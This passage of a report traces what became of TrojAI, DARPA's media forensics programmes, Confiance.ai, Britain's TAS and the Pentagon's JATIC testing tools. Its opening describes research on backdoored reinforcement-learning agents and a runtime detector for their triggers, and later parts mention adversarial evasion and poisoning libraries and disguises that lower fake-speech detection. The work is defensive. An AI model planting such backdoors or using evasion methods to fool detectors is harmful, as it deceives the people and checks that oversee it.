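The talk appears to be Black Hat's *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which, according to its abstract, presents a way to detect backdoors while an agent is running. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) give the technical details in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. They trained two agents, one clean and one with a backdoor, to cross a grid while avoiding lava. Their detector learned the agent's normal internal activity and raised an alarm when that activity changed. It detected up to 92%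 of runs that contained a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of clean runs.

Vyas and colleagues trained these agents themselves instead of using the models that NIST released. But the lava grid came from a 2021 paper by Chace Ashcraft, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and colleagues. Ashcraft was one of TrojAI's evaluators, and two of the programme's rounds also used lava grids. The Turing team therefore built on work by someone in the programme, which is a weaker form of adoption than the one Reese described.

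The Alan Turing Institute describes *Neural Watchdog*, the software from this research, as a firewall for neural networks, which matches Reese's description. The software's instructions include credits for several other projects but not for TrojAI. Few people seem to have adopted it. A software index recorded eight stars, which are equivalent to bookmarks, and no copies by other developers. The research continued, and Vyas (2025) included the detector in a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

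A clearer case of outside use is *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which tests a new detector's accuracy and speed on TrojAI's models. It also uses features the evaluators designed, such as the separate training and test sets and the increasing difficulty of the rounds. The paper describes TrojAI as a challenging benchmark that IARPA developed. This wording suggests that the researchers were outside the programme, although it doesn't rule out IARPA funding.

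Other recent work comes from the programme's own people, at the Applied Physics Laboratory and NIST, so it does not count as follow-on adoption. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) created new backdoored agents in four environments to help researchers study defences. The paper appeared about five months after the research teams had finished, so some of the evaluators' work outlasted the main contracts.

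Carnegie Mellon's backdoor-finding tool, which DARPA funded through XAI, is an earlier example of TrojAI data being used outside IARPA's own teams. Clear examples from 2026 are harder to find. Some outside researchers have evidently found the data useful, but these few cases do not show that it is a standard.

There is less evidence that anyone has used the detectors in practice. Reese hoped they would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models, much as Draper had hoped for ART. Reese also wanted an organisation to test models before the government bought them, as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods. He thought some of the teams might start companies, but he named no agency or business that was already using their software.

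## DARPA's media forensics programmes and their handover to an outside institute

In March 2025, DARPA handed its work on fake media to the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), which is related to Underwriters Laboratories, the safety tester that Reese used as a model. The work came from two programmes, Media Forensics (MediFor), which began in 2016, and Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which ran from 2020 to September 2024. They are a borderline case of AI assurance because they checked media rather than AI systems, but they are worth following because DARPA named its successor and announced what the successor would do.

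### Detection, attribution and characterisation

DARPA's *SemaFor* sets out three tasks. Detection means deciding whether media is generated or altered. Attribution means deciding whether it comes from a particular organisation or person. Characterisation means judging whether its maker had a malicious purpose. Suppose a video shows a finance minister announcing that the banks will close. A detector might show that software generated the mouth movements, and an attribution tool might indicate that the video doesn't match the ministry's usual output. Characterisation is harder because a satirist and a fraudster can use the same software.

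"Semantic" refers to errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. DARPA expected detectors that rely on statistical traces to become easier to fool. It argued that a forger would have to get every meaningful detail right, while a defender needs to find only one mistake. This argument omits false alarms, which can occur because some real people wear mismatched earrings. If a system runs 20 independent checks and each wrongly flags about 1% of genuine pictures, the system will flag about 18% of them.

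DARPA (2019) told bidders that existing detectors were "fragile" against many kinds of manipulation and set the goal of making them "highly robust".

### What NIST's tests found

NIST ran MediFor's evaluations every year from 2017 to 2020. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) describe the second in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*. To score a detector, the evaluators had to know exactly what had been done to each image, which is nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards. So they had people edit images with a tool that recorded every step and marked the affected pixels. Other software added further edits to these images or produced altered images on its own. People alone made 30% of the altered images in the main test.

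Twenty-five teams took part and chose which tasks to enter. The table gives the best result for five of those tasks. As in TrojAI, a ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many of the "yes" cases the same detector caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of the "no" cases.

| Question | Teams | Best ROC-AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has someone altered this image? | 17 | 0.83 | 47% |
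| Has someone altered this video? | 4 | 0.59 | 12% |
| Does this image contain part of that one? | 4 | 0.77 | 62% |
| Does this image show the event it claims to? | 2 | 0.85 | 48% |
| Did this camera take this image? | 8 | 0.87 | 77% |

The main image task had 3,265 altered images and 14,156 genuine ones. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine images, or about 710, the best detector caught about 1,530 of the altered ones (47%). The runner-up caught 28%. On video, the best teams did little better than guessing. The best score for locating the altered part of an image was 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation to the true edits. That score came from a different team than the best detector.

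These figures come from an open evaluation, in which teams ran their software on their own computers. NIST also held a sequestered test, but Lee and colleagues do not report its results.

The 2018 event included what NIST believed was the first such challenge on images made with generative adversarial networks, then a leading way to produce realistic fakes. Many of the fakes also contained ordinary edits such as colour changes, so a detector could succeed without detecting the AI-generated content. Lee and colleagues advise caution with these results.

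*2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) gives results from the final round, which had 20,000 images and 82 detection systems from 12 teams. The best ROC-AUC was 0.81, slightly below the 2018 figure, but NIST had used new images and added new manipulations, so the two scores don't show whether detectors had improved. One system reached 0.855 by skipping 37% of the images. An analyst might well prefer a tool that skips images it can't assess.

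No test of this kind can cover every way an image might be edited. Fiscus and colleagues calculated that testing 70 editing operations at two strengths, with 125 examples per strength, would take 17,500 images. But manipulated images had gone through about four operations on average, and testing every sequence of four would take 6 billion images.

### An open contest with few entrants

When MediFor ended, NIST opened its evaluation to anyone and reused the programme's data. NIST said it had released the datasets to more than 500 people and 200 organisations in 26 countries and regions since 2016. For the 2020–21 round, 224 researchers received data and 59 participants registered.

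As with TrojAI, far fewer people competed than wanted the data. The leaderboards for NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* list only two teams in the main image task and none in the altered-video task. The latest entries date from June 2024, when a team from CERTH, a Greek research centre, scored 0.82 at detecting deepfake videos. NIST now lists the evaluation as finished.

The top score in the image task, 0.994, also calls for caution. It belongs to Mayachitra, a company that took part in MediFor and had scored 0.81 in the 2020 evaluation. The open contest reused test images from 2019, and the label on Mayachitra's 2020 entry suggests that the system was trained on data from 2017 to 2019. If the company's later entry was also trained on those images, the score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar ones. A public test of fake media needs a steady supply of new material to avoid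 this problem and to keep up with changes in the fakes.

### The catalogue and AI FORCE

One SemaFor contract, with the data and evaluation company PAR Government Systems, was worth $11.9 million, according to Syracuse University. By March 2024, DARPA reported "hundreds of analytics and methods" from its two programmes. An analytic is a piece of software that performs one kind of check. DARPA promised to keep adding SemaFor's open-source analytics to the public catalogue as they matured.

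It is unclear whether anyone still updates the catalogue. A third party hosts it, and the site's home page, *What is Semantic Forensics?*, tells visitors to check back often for new capabilities. But in August 2026 a page on the same site still described SemaFor as the current funder of its challenges, nearly two years after the programme ended. That suggests the site is neglected, though developers may still maintain the software elsewhere.

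The challenges were called AI FORCE (AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations). They addressed a gap in SemaFor, whose evaluations had been closed to outsiders. AI FORCE's *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* lists four challenges in the original schedule, between May and August 2024. In the first, entrants would separate AI-generated images from real ones, and in the second they would identify which model had generated an image. The third concerned video avatars. Many people use these legitimately, so entrants would have to tell whether the person shown or someone else was controlling the avatar. The fourth was on synthetic speech.

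The August 2026 version, AI FORCE's *Challenge 2*, lists only the first two and gives no results for either. The other two may never have run under that name.

### What the institute took on

DSRI belongs to UL Research Institutes, the non-profit research body that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. Its deal with DARPA is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a US agency can share staff, facilities and knowledge with a partner but can't pay it. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the institute would manage AI FORCE, announce the results and award research grants at academic conferences.

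In May 2025, DARPA separately gave the company Aptima a contract to turn SemaFor's research into commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

The Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) has since sponsored three challenges, under the name SAFE instead of AI FORCE. The first was on synthetic speech, as the fourth AI FORCE challenge had been. It drew 12 teams and more than 700 submissions in its first round of 70 days, according to Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*. The second, on video, also drew 12 teams, with more than 600 submissions in 90 days. In the third, entrants had to detect and locate edits in images, and they uploaded their detectors to DSRI's own testing platform. The first two had run on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing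 AI models. A team from Politecnico di Milano won every task in the third challenge, according to the university's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026).

Only twelve teams entered, including groups from Japan, China and South Korea, but they repeatedly submitted new versions, which few entrants did at NIST's open contest. The Digital Safety Research Institute advertised that the most promising speech detectors "may be eligible" for grants and offered travel money to the best teams, but it is unclear whether anyone has received a grant.

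The institute is new to this work, but many of the people involved have done it before. Aptima, Systems & Technology Research (STR) and Drexel University helped to organise the speech and video challenges. GovConWire's *DARPA Names Research Teams to Develop Manipulated Media Detection Tools* lists STR among the leaders of SemaFor's research teams, and Drexel had collected data for MediFor. Politecnico di Milano and Purdue University, which came first and second in the speech challenge, had entered MediFor's 2020 evaluation as a joint team. DARPA's programmes therefore left a working community as well as software, but its members' later work is not follow-on adoption, because DARPA had paid many of them before.

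### Old detectors and newer fakes

The speech challenge is the most direct test of what SemaFor left behind. Its organisers set the difficulty of the first task so that two of the programme's detectors each had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real recordings correctly passed. Only Politecnico di Milano beat this, with 0.87, while Purdue scored 0.77.

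The two inherited detectors could therefore still compete in 2025 on speech from 13 generators, including recent commercial ones. However, the comparison favours them because the organisers had their scores when preparing the task, while the entrants never saw the recordings. No team scored 0.65 or higher on its first attempt.

The organisers also tested disguises for fake speech against their existing detectors and chose the ones that lowered detection most. They added car noise or echo, or played the fake through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. The winning detector caught 79% of untouched fakes, 67% of those put through ordinary processing such as compression, and 39% of those disguised in these ways.

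In *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026) tested entrants on video from 13 generators and 21 sources of real footage, from drone films to old broadcasts. They gave ten of the generators a frame and a description from each of 100 real videos, so the real and fake clips showed similar things. A detector therefore could not succeed just by learning that fakes tend to show certain subjects, such as sunsets.

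The older detector in this test came from Drexel, which had trained it on earlier generators. The paper doesn't call it a SemaFor product, so it is only a rough stand-in for one. The table compares its ROC-AUC with those of the two best entries.

| | Naples | Milan | Older Drexel detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched clips | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| After processing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The older detector was still better than guessing, but it had fallen well behind. It caught only 44% of the fakes after processing, mostly of the kind that happens when people share videos, such as resizing, compression or adding a caption. The top five teams' average score fell from 0.88 on untouched clips to 0.77 after one common form of compression, and to 0.62 when someone filmed the clips from a screen. These detectors were not "highly robust", even though their developers had a year more than SemaFor's.

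Training on fakes from many generators mattered less than the organisers expected. A team from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea used fakes from only one generator and scored 0.88. Like most of the leading teams, it also passed real footage through the part of a generator that compresses and rebuilds images. The rebuilt footage looks almost the same as the original but carries the generator's traces, so a detector trained on both versions has to learn the traces instead of the content.

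This success counts against SemaFor's founding idea. DARPA had expected statistical traces to lose their value and errors of meaning to become the better clue. Trapeznikov and colleagues report that newer generators make fewer such errors, while some of the best detectors learned from traces. *Seeing What Matters* (2025), which presents the method behind the winning entry from the University of Naples, lists the European Union and an Italian national programme as its declared funders, rather than DARPA.

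Even the best entries were far from ready to screen a large website. None worked well when limited to flagging fewer than 1% of genuine videos. At a rate of 1%, a site that receives a million genuine videos a day would flag 10,000 of them.

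## France's Confiance.ai and Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

DARPA passed its media forensics work to an outside institute, whereas Confiance.ai's partners set up their own organisation to look after what they had made. Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme (TAS) ran at about the same time and cost a similar amount. It mainly paid for university research, so its legacy depends more on the people who worked on it than on tools.

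### An engineering method for AI in products

Confiance.ai grew from 13 founding partners to a network of about 50 organisations, including start-ups, according to the IT services company Sopra Steria, one of the founders. On 7 March 2024, the partners opened the programme's results to outside researchers and companies. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes these results as a "digital common good", made up of an engineering method and open-source software for applying it.

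The method is "end-to-end", meaning it covers an AI component from the definition of its task to its use in a finished product. A hypothetical camera system that looks for scratches on car doors illustrates what such a method has to cover.

The engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work safely and effectively. For the door-inspection system, these might be six paint colours, the factory's usual lighting and a fixed distance from the camera. The engineers then replace the general aim of trustworthiness with requirements they can measure, such as missing fewer than 1% of scratched doors and rejecting no more than 5% of good ones.

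Next, they collect and label photographs, and check that these cover the whole domain. If the collection has very few scratched white doors, the network may never learn to recognise a scratch on white paint. One tool in IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* speeds up labelling by using pre-trained models to generate annotations.

The engineers then test the system on doors it has not seen. If it finds the scratches on all of 300 scratched doors, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, because a system that missed exactly 1% would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing six colours separately takes 1,800 scratched doors, and lowering the limit to 0.1% raises that to about 18,000. A good factory may take years to produce that many, so the engineers also need other evidence, such as tests with blurred or darkened images.

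After installing the system, the engineers monitor it. If the factory introduces a seventh colour, the system is operating outside its domain, and people should inspect doors of that colour until the engineers have tested the system again. DARPA's continual assurance is based on the same idea.

This approach suits a door inspector because somebody can list the conditions it will meet, which isn't possible for a chatbot that people might ask anything. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper by the British research network Responsible AI UK and Confiance.ai's successor organisation, makes this point about general-purpose models. It reports significant progress in assessing older kinds of machine learning within a defined domain, but describes large language models as far harder to assess.

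Renault, a founding partner of Confiance.ai, wanted help with AI in its factories. Antoine Leblanc, a manufacturing specialist at Renault, told IRT SystemX that trustworthy AI has to keep working well over time. He criticised commercial products for relying on services that would not last, and said some were far removed from what people in factories know. The programme was meant to give Renault's staff tools for checking their own data. Leblanc's account is good evidence of what a manufacturer needed, but it doesn't show that the tools reduced defects or costs.

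Researchers also developed a way to build a body of knowledge, a reference work to support the method. They identify relevant documents, extract the concepts, standards and recommended practices, and connect them in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. For example, an engineer worried about changes in lighting could follow the links to a relevant standard and then to a suitable test.

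The programme's catalogue listed more than 60 software components, while the French trade publication ActuIA puts the number at more than 100. Neither figure shows how many still work or have a maintainer. The catalogue was still in use as a reference in November 2025, more than a year after the programme ended, when RAi UK directed readers to it for examples of toolkits.

### The association that took over

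The partners had announced a foundation to preserve and spread their results. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit launched in 2025, now does this work, according to its profile in b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*. IRT SystemX founded it with large industrial companies. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* also invites small companies, universities, regulators and certification bodies to join. This gives the association a broader base than the original consortium, in which the companies that paid for the research also helped choose it.

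The association started from Confiance.ai's guidelines and tools and committed to updating them. ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI* lists the association's new topics, which include generative AI for managing technical knowledge, models that combine physics with machine learning, and cybersecurity. The association plans to work on these through practical cases from industry and add what it learns to the method. The method would soon look dated without these additions, because the partners planned the programme before chatbots came into wide use.

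It is harder to tell who uses the results. The association's profile describes them as validated on industrial uses such as autonomous systems and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need repair), without identifying any users in that description. Some of the validation probably took place at companies that had belonged to Confiance.ai, and use by those companies is not follow-on adoption.

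Plans for a trustworthy AI label have moved slowly. In 2023, Confiance.ai agreed to create a Franco-German label with a German consortium led by the technology organisation VDE, according to Sopra Steria. In late 2025, RAi UK said a wider group, the AI Trust Alliance, was still working towards a similar label.

The joint paper also reports that general toolkits often fail to meet the certification rules of high-risk industries, that audits cost more than many small companies can afford, and that much of the evaluation still has to be done by hand. It describes moving the approaches of Confiance.ai, TAS and a similar German project into mainstream industry as "a significant challenge". This assessment is more credible because the association helped write the paper and has good reason to promote its tools.

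### The British hub and its nodes

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of Britain's research councils, funded TAS through its Strategic Priorities Fund. The technical annex to *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), which the consultancy Technopolis produced for UKRI, gives TAS a budget of £33.9 million and lists the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Transport among the programme's government partners. TAS aimed to enable trust in autonomous systems and ensure that they are "safe, reliable, resilient, and ethical". Unlike with GARD's numerical targets, nobody could say exactly when TAS had reached this goal.

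In June 2020, a partnership of the University of Southampton, King's College London and the University of Nottingham won the award to run the programme's central hub. The programme was to have seven research nodes, each with its own theme, such as security or resilience (University of Southampton, 2020). UKRI launched six (UKRI, *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*). For the remaining theme, responsibility, it offered £3 million for separate projects that would bring in the social sciences, arts and humanities (UKRI, 2021).

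These disciplines mattered because the hub wanted systems to be both trustworthy and trusted, and one does not guarantee the other. The security node, at Lancaster and Cranfield universities, therefore worked on attacks and defences and also held focus groups about autonomous transport. In its final report, TAS-S (2024) found that people worried about hacking, too little testing, unpredictable situations and job losses. Their trust in the technology also correlated with their trust in its makers and regulators.

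The hub also funded practical projects. In one, researchers from York and Southampton worked with hospitals on a prototype robot to help assess patients in emergency departments. The robot was meant to shorten waiting times and reduce doctors' workload.

### Training inside and alongside the research

The hub had a skills programme from the start. Its slides for a 2021 workshop (TAS Hub, 2021) list a doctoral training network, internships and fellowships in industry, and a "Syllabus Lab" for new teaching material. Universities, companies and professional bodies collaborated on the Syllabus Lab, which was meant for both students and people already in work. It responded to a concern that engineers were learning too little about ethics and about explaining their systems to the people affected.

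The hub also set aside up to £5 million for small projects, including proof-of-concept work by early-career researchers, projects led by industry and exchanges between organisations. Each project would be worth £50,000 to £150,000, so the full amount could fund between 33 and 100 of them.

The hub also gave awards to doctoral students and postdocs for work they had already done. These awards may help the winners' careers, but they are weak evidence of training because they recognise ability the winners had already shown.

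The doctoral training network raises a different problem, because two students who took part in the hub's activities were enrolled at Horizon, a separate centre for doctoral training. Horizon CDT's *The TAS Hub’s Doctoral Training Network (DTN)* (2021) reports that a Horizon student gave a talk in the network's seminar series. That student had joined Horizon in 2018, two years before the hub existed. Horizon CDT's *Second-year PhD candidate joins UKRI TAS Hub* (2023) reports that another Horizon student joined a hub project in 2023, during the second year of a doctorate on a different subject.

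Both students may well have benefited from TAS. But if Horizon and TAS each counted everyone who took part in their activities, adding the two totals would count these students twice. A fairer count would separate people whose posts TAS paid for from those who only attended its events or joined a project temporarily.

### Where the researchers went

Between November 2020 and October 2024, the security node involved 34 people: 12 senior academics, 15 postdocs, five doctoral students and two project managers. The table shows what the node recorded about training and careers.

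| Measure | What the security node recorded | What this cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 15 postdocs and five doctoral students | How much each person learned |
| Theses | A best doctoral thesis award | How good the other theses were |
| Next jobs | Destinations in six countries; employers include IBM Research, Caterpillar and In-Space Missions | Whether the new jobs involve AI assurance |
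| Companies | Mindgard, an AI security company with venture capital funding | Whether the founders would have started it anyway |

The list of employers is encouraging because it shows that companies wanted to hire the node's researchers. But someone who moves to Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, might work on the safety of autonomous diggers or on something unrelated. A job title would help settle this, and a follow-up a few years later would help more. The six countries are the United States, Britain, Sweden, Brazil, France and Germany, so some of the skills Britain paid for are now in use elsewhere. This is a loss if the purpose was to strengthen British industry, but not if it was to make autonomous systems safer in general.

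One node's record is not enough to judge the whole programme, because the other five nodes worked on different subjects and their researchers may have had different opportunities. For example, a security specialist can probably find work in industry more easily than a philosopher who studies responsibility.

In its final year, the British node had nine postdocs and five doctoral students. That is nearly as many junior researchers as the U.S. Army Research Office expected IARPA's whole TrojAI programme to support, which was 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year across all its teams. The comparison is rough because the American figure is a plan from before the research began, while the British one counts people who actually worked on the project.

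In August 2024 the hub interviewed three early-career researchers who had received its grants on its Living with AI Podcast (2024). They worked on telepresence, explainable AI for self-driving vehicles, and the role of responsible AI in personal relationships. One of them, Eike Schneiders, is now a lecturer in computer science, according to the University of Southampton's *UKRI EPSRC*, and so has evidently stayed in research. But a programme is more likely to interview people whose careers are going well, so such examples are weak evidence about the typical trainee.

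Training across several disciplines can also make an academic career harder. Living with Machines, a history and data science programme paid for by the same fund as TAS, carried out its own evaluation in 2022. Nearly everyone consulted mentioned how hard it is to apply for academic jobs with mainly interdisciplinary publications, because most university departments still hire for a single discipline. The team responded by publishing in traditional journals. TAS combined engineering with law and social science, so its researchers may have faced the same problem.

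### Would they have entered the field anyway?

Even a complete list of trainees' later jobs would not show how many work in the field because of the programme. Suppose a programme trains 20 people, and five years later 12 of them work on AI assurance. If nine of those 12 would have entered the field anyway, the programme added only three people to it. Nobody can count those nine directly, because nobody can observe what they would have done without the training.

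Evaluators could estimate this number by following applicants who narrowly missed getting the same posts. These applicants would probably have had similar interests and abilities to the people hired, so a difference between the two groups' later careers could be due to the programme. But many of the unsuccessful applicants would have found posts on similar projects, so the comparison would show the programme's advantage over other training rather than over no training.

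Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters, although it concerns publications, not careers. The evaluators measured how often policy documents cited research, on a scale where the average for British papers is 1. Papers paid for by the fund scored 1.71, while other papers by the same researchers from the same period scored 1.51. Most of the funded papers' advantage over the British average therefore came from who received the money. The 0.20 difference between the two scores may partly reflect the choice of subjects, since the fund favoured topics that government departments wanted to know about.

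Comparing people's records before and after a programme works less well for doctoral students, who have little or no earlier record. Their careers are also the ones a programme is most likely to change, because a student choosing a thesis topic may go wherever there is a funded place, while a professor of computer security will usually remain one with or without a particular grant.

Better tracking is possible. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, has twice commissioned research on what happened to former holders of its early-career fellowships. CRAC's *STEM and research careers* (2025) describes the second round, which covered three fellowship schemes. Such a study can include people whose careers went badly as well as those with visible success. It still needs a comparison group to show what difference the fellowships made.

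### What the independent evaluation covered

Technopolis evaluated the whole £831 million fund, which had supported 34 programmes, and judged it good value for money overall. This is weak evidence about TAS, which Technopolis did not choose as one of its eight case studies. Only four programmes had put a monetary figure on their benefits, and by April 2025 only five had completed a final impact evaluation, although the evaluators had originally expected 12.

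The evaluation gives one example of TAS influencing policy. Britain's Department for Transport used information from the hub when it developed its 2025 *Transport AI Action Plan*, which sets out how the department is working with AI. The department had been a programme partner, so the influence came through a planned relationship. Technopolis does not identify a specific finding that changed the plan.

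The evaluation's figures include almost nothing about trained people. The fund's awards from the research councils consisted of 670 research grants, eight fellowships and one training grant, so most junior researchers would have learned while working on research grants, as they did in the security node. For one part of the evaluation, the evaluators used UKRI's research-outcome database to count ten types of output, from publications to spin-out companies, but trained people were not among them.

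The evaluators also carried out their interviews and surveys too soon, between March and July 2025, less than a year after the security node finished. They expected results to take two to three years to appear after a programme ended. Effects on careers can take longer still, because a new postdoc may need several temporary posts before finding a permanent one.

### Responsible AI UK

Some of the programme's leadership moved into a broader network, Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). Its chief executive, Gopal Ramchurn, also directed the TAS hub, according to the network's *RAi Annual Report 2023-24* (2024). RAi UK covers responsible AI in general, including health care and education, whereas TAS concentrated on autonomous systems. Its *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes joint projects in India and research partnerships in the United States.

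Keeping the same director may have prevented relationships from being lost. The leaders of an air pollution programme in the same fund told Technopolis that nobody had planned enough for its legacy at the start. Without a clear successor, its network was at risk of breaking up. TAS was succeeded by Responsible AI UK, which cannot give autonomous systems the same attention because its remit is broader.

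Responsible AI UK has also linked the British and French efforts through a partnership with the European Trustworthy AI Association. In April 2025 the two held a workshop in London for researchers, policymakers and companies. In a joint paper, they ask how to create a lasting, international equivalent of the TAS hub. The association already has an open membership and a set of tools to maintain, but to become such a body it would also need money for doctoral and postdoctoral posts like those the British programme provided.

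## How the Pentagon's AI testing office took up the tools

Confiance.ai's successor still has to show that companies outside the original consortium use its tools, but DARPA had a likely user in its own department. The Pentagon formed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and CDAO took on tools from both XAI and GARD. In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office.

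The tools went into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO programme that develops software for testing AI models. CDAO asked companies for prototypes on 21 November 2022, as Bennet (2022) reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*. According to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*, JATIC has funding from fiscal year 2023 to fiscal year 2029, which ends in September 2029. If the funding continues until then, JATIC will end eight years after XAI and five years after GARD.

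### What CDAO wanted

According to CDAO's February 2024 briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, military programmes were each paying for their own testing tools, but many still wanted shared ones. CDAO thought that the military's testers knew too little about AI, that tools were hard to move between computing environments, and that too few tools reproduced realistic conditions. It hoped to get testers without expertise in AI to "an ~80-90% solution".

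Five of the eleven tools listed in the briefing already existed as open-source software, including Armory, ART and XAITK. CDAO could therefore spend its money on making research code easier to install and use, rather than on commissioning a new attack library or saliency package.

CDAO divides the testing of military AI into four parts: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people working with it, and the whole system on representative missions against a realistic enemy. JATIC covers only the first, and it began with image classification and object detection. CDAO chose that part because a tool for testing models can serve many missions, while the other parts require knowledge of a particular system. A drone's object detector could therefore pass every JATIC test and still be of little help to the drone's operator.

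### Armory's return to the public

Two Six Technologies started JATIC's version of Armory in 2023 by cloning the one it had built for GARD. Its *Armory open-source strategy*, a document for JATIC's leaders, explains that the company kept the clone on a closed server because CDAO had not yet decided how to handle open-source software. As the company had expected, the two versions came to "diverge radically".

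Two Six then proposed that the JATIC version replace the original in public, under the name armory-library. It published version 23.12 on 5 December 2023 (Two Six Technologies, 2023). Under the plan, the public copy would be the authoritative one, and JATIC's server would check it for changes about once a minute. Private planning notes would stay on the military side. Military testers would have the same code as everyone else and would benefit if an outsider reported a fault.

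According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, the new version specialises in evasion attacks, and its developers have left poisoning, which the old version, GARD's Armory, covered, for later releases.

Armory-library also has a much smaller public following than GARD's version. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* shows 183 bookmarks and 66 copies by other developers for GARD's version, compared with 18 and 5 for armory-library. DepScope's *armory-library* reported three downloads a week in May 2026. The packaged version was then 24.6.1, which dates from June 2024 under Two Six's date-based numbering. These figures may exclude military testers, who can get the code from JATIC's own server.

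### A smaller ART for defence work

IBM worked with JATIC to create the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART). *DATAWorks* gives drones and surveillance as examples of the defence uses IBM had in mind.

HEART offers a selection of the attacks and defences in the ART library. The selection covers physical and digital attacks, different kinds of change to an image, and attackers with and without access to the model's internals. IBM added guides, worked examples, records that help a tester check the quality of an assessment, and an application for people who write little code.

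A short list makes it easier for a tester who has never attacked a model to choose among ART's many methods, but it leaves out some that an enemy could use. Like armory-library, HEART depends on ART's maintainers.

piwheels' *heart-library* lists twelve releases between 1 April 2024 and 8 July 2025. The last of these came out one day after ART's version 1.20.1.

### XAITK's change of customer

XAITK took longer to reach CDAO. Kitware joined XAI in 2017, and a one-year follow-on effort allowed it to build the first version of the toolkit, according to Kitware (2023). Before CDAO existed, Kitware was discussing xaitk-saliency with CDAO's predecessor, the Joint AI Center, as a possible part of the center's testing process.

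In December 2023, Kitware announced a $1.7 million award for open-source testing software. Most of the work the company described was on its Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which imitates changes in a camera's settings. A tester could use it to find out whether a small change in a satellite camera's focal length makes a model miss objects. NRTK grew out of earlier research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

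A second phase worth $2.2 million followed in November 2024 and covered both XAITK and NRTK (Kitware, 2024). Kitware describes it as a one-year award but does not say how much went to each toolkit. If the year began with the announcement, the funding ended in about November 2025, nearly four years before JATIC's planned end.

In all three cases, the companies that had worked on the tools for DARPA later adapted them for JATIC. This preserved knowledge of the code, but much of the activity around the tools since 2023 doesn't count as follow-on adoption because it comes from developers DARPA had already paid. CDAO's decision to pay for the tools is better evidence that someone outside DARPA valued them.

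### How MAITE connects the tools

Tools from different companies rarely work together. One might need a dataset as a folder of files and another as a table in memory, so a tester has to write code to convert between them. If a tester has four models, three datasets and five testing tools, all with different formats, connecting every tool to every model and dataset takes up to (4 + 3) × 5 = 35 converters. With one common format, each model, dataset and tool needs at most one converter, for a maximum of 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

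JATIC's common format is MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* defines five types of component:

- A dataset returns any item on request, together with the correct answer and notes about that item.
- A data loader passes items along in batches.
- An augmentation alters a batch, for example by blurring the images.
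- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns its predictions.
- A metric compares the predictions with the correct answers.

For each type of component, MAITE specifies the required functions and the kinds of data that go in and out. A developer can meet these requirements without building on MAITE's code. A program called a type checker then looks for mismatches before anyone runs a test.

The developers of existing tools still had to adapt them. According to XAITK's *JATIC*, Kitware considered replacing xaitk-saliency's own interface for object detectors or wrapping it. XAITK's release notes list adapters for classifiers and detectors that follow JATIC's format, and an example that uses xaitk-saliency with Armory.

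A type checker can't catch every mistake. Suppose a detector describes a box by its left, top, right and bottom edges as (100, 50, 140, 90), which makes the box 40 pixels wide and 40 high. If a metric reads the last two numbers as a width and a height, it will treat the box as 140 wide and 90 high. Both formats are four numbers, so the type checker reports no error even though the score is wrong. MAITE's written definitions specify what a component's data should mean, but the developer has to follow them.

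### One test from model to report

In April 2024, CDAO demonstrated the tools on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, 2024) describes a workflow for two imaginary users, a junior test engineer and an advanced AI developer.

A junior engineer might use the tools as follows to test a model that finds vehicles in such images. The results are invented, and the score runs from 0 to 1.

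| Step | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put the model and dataset into the common format | MAITE | The type checker finds no mismatch |
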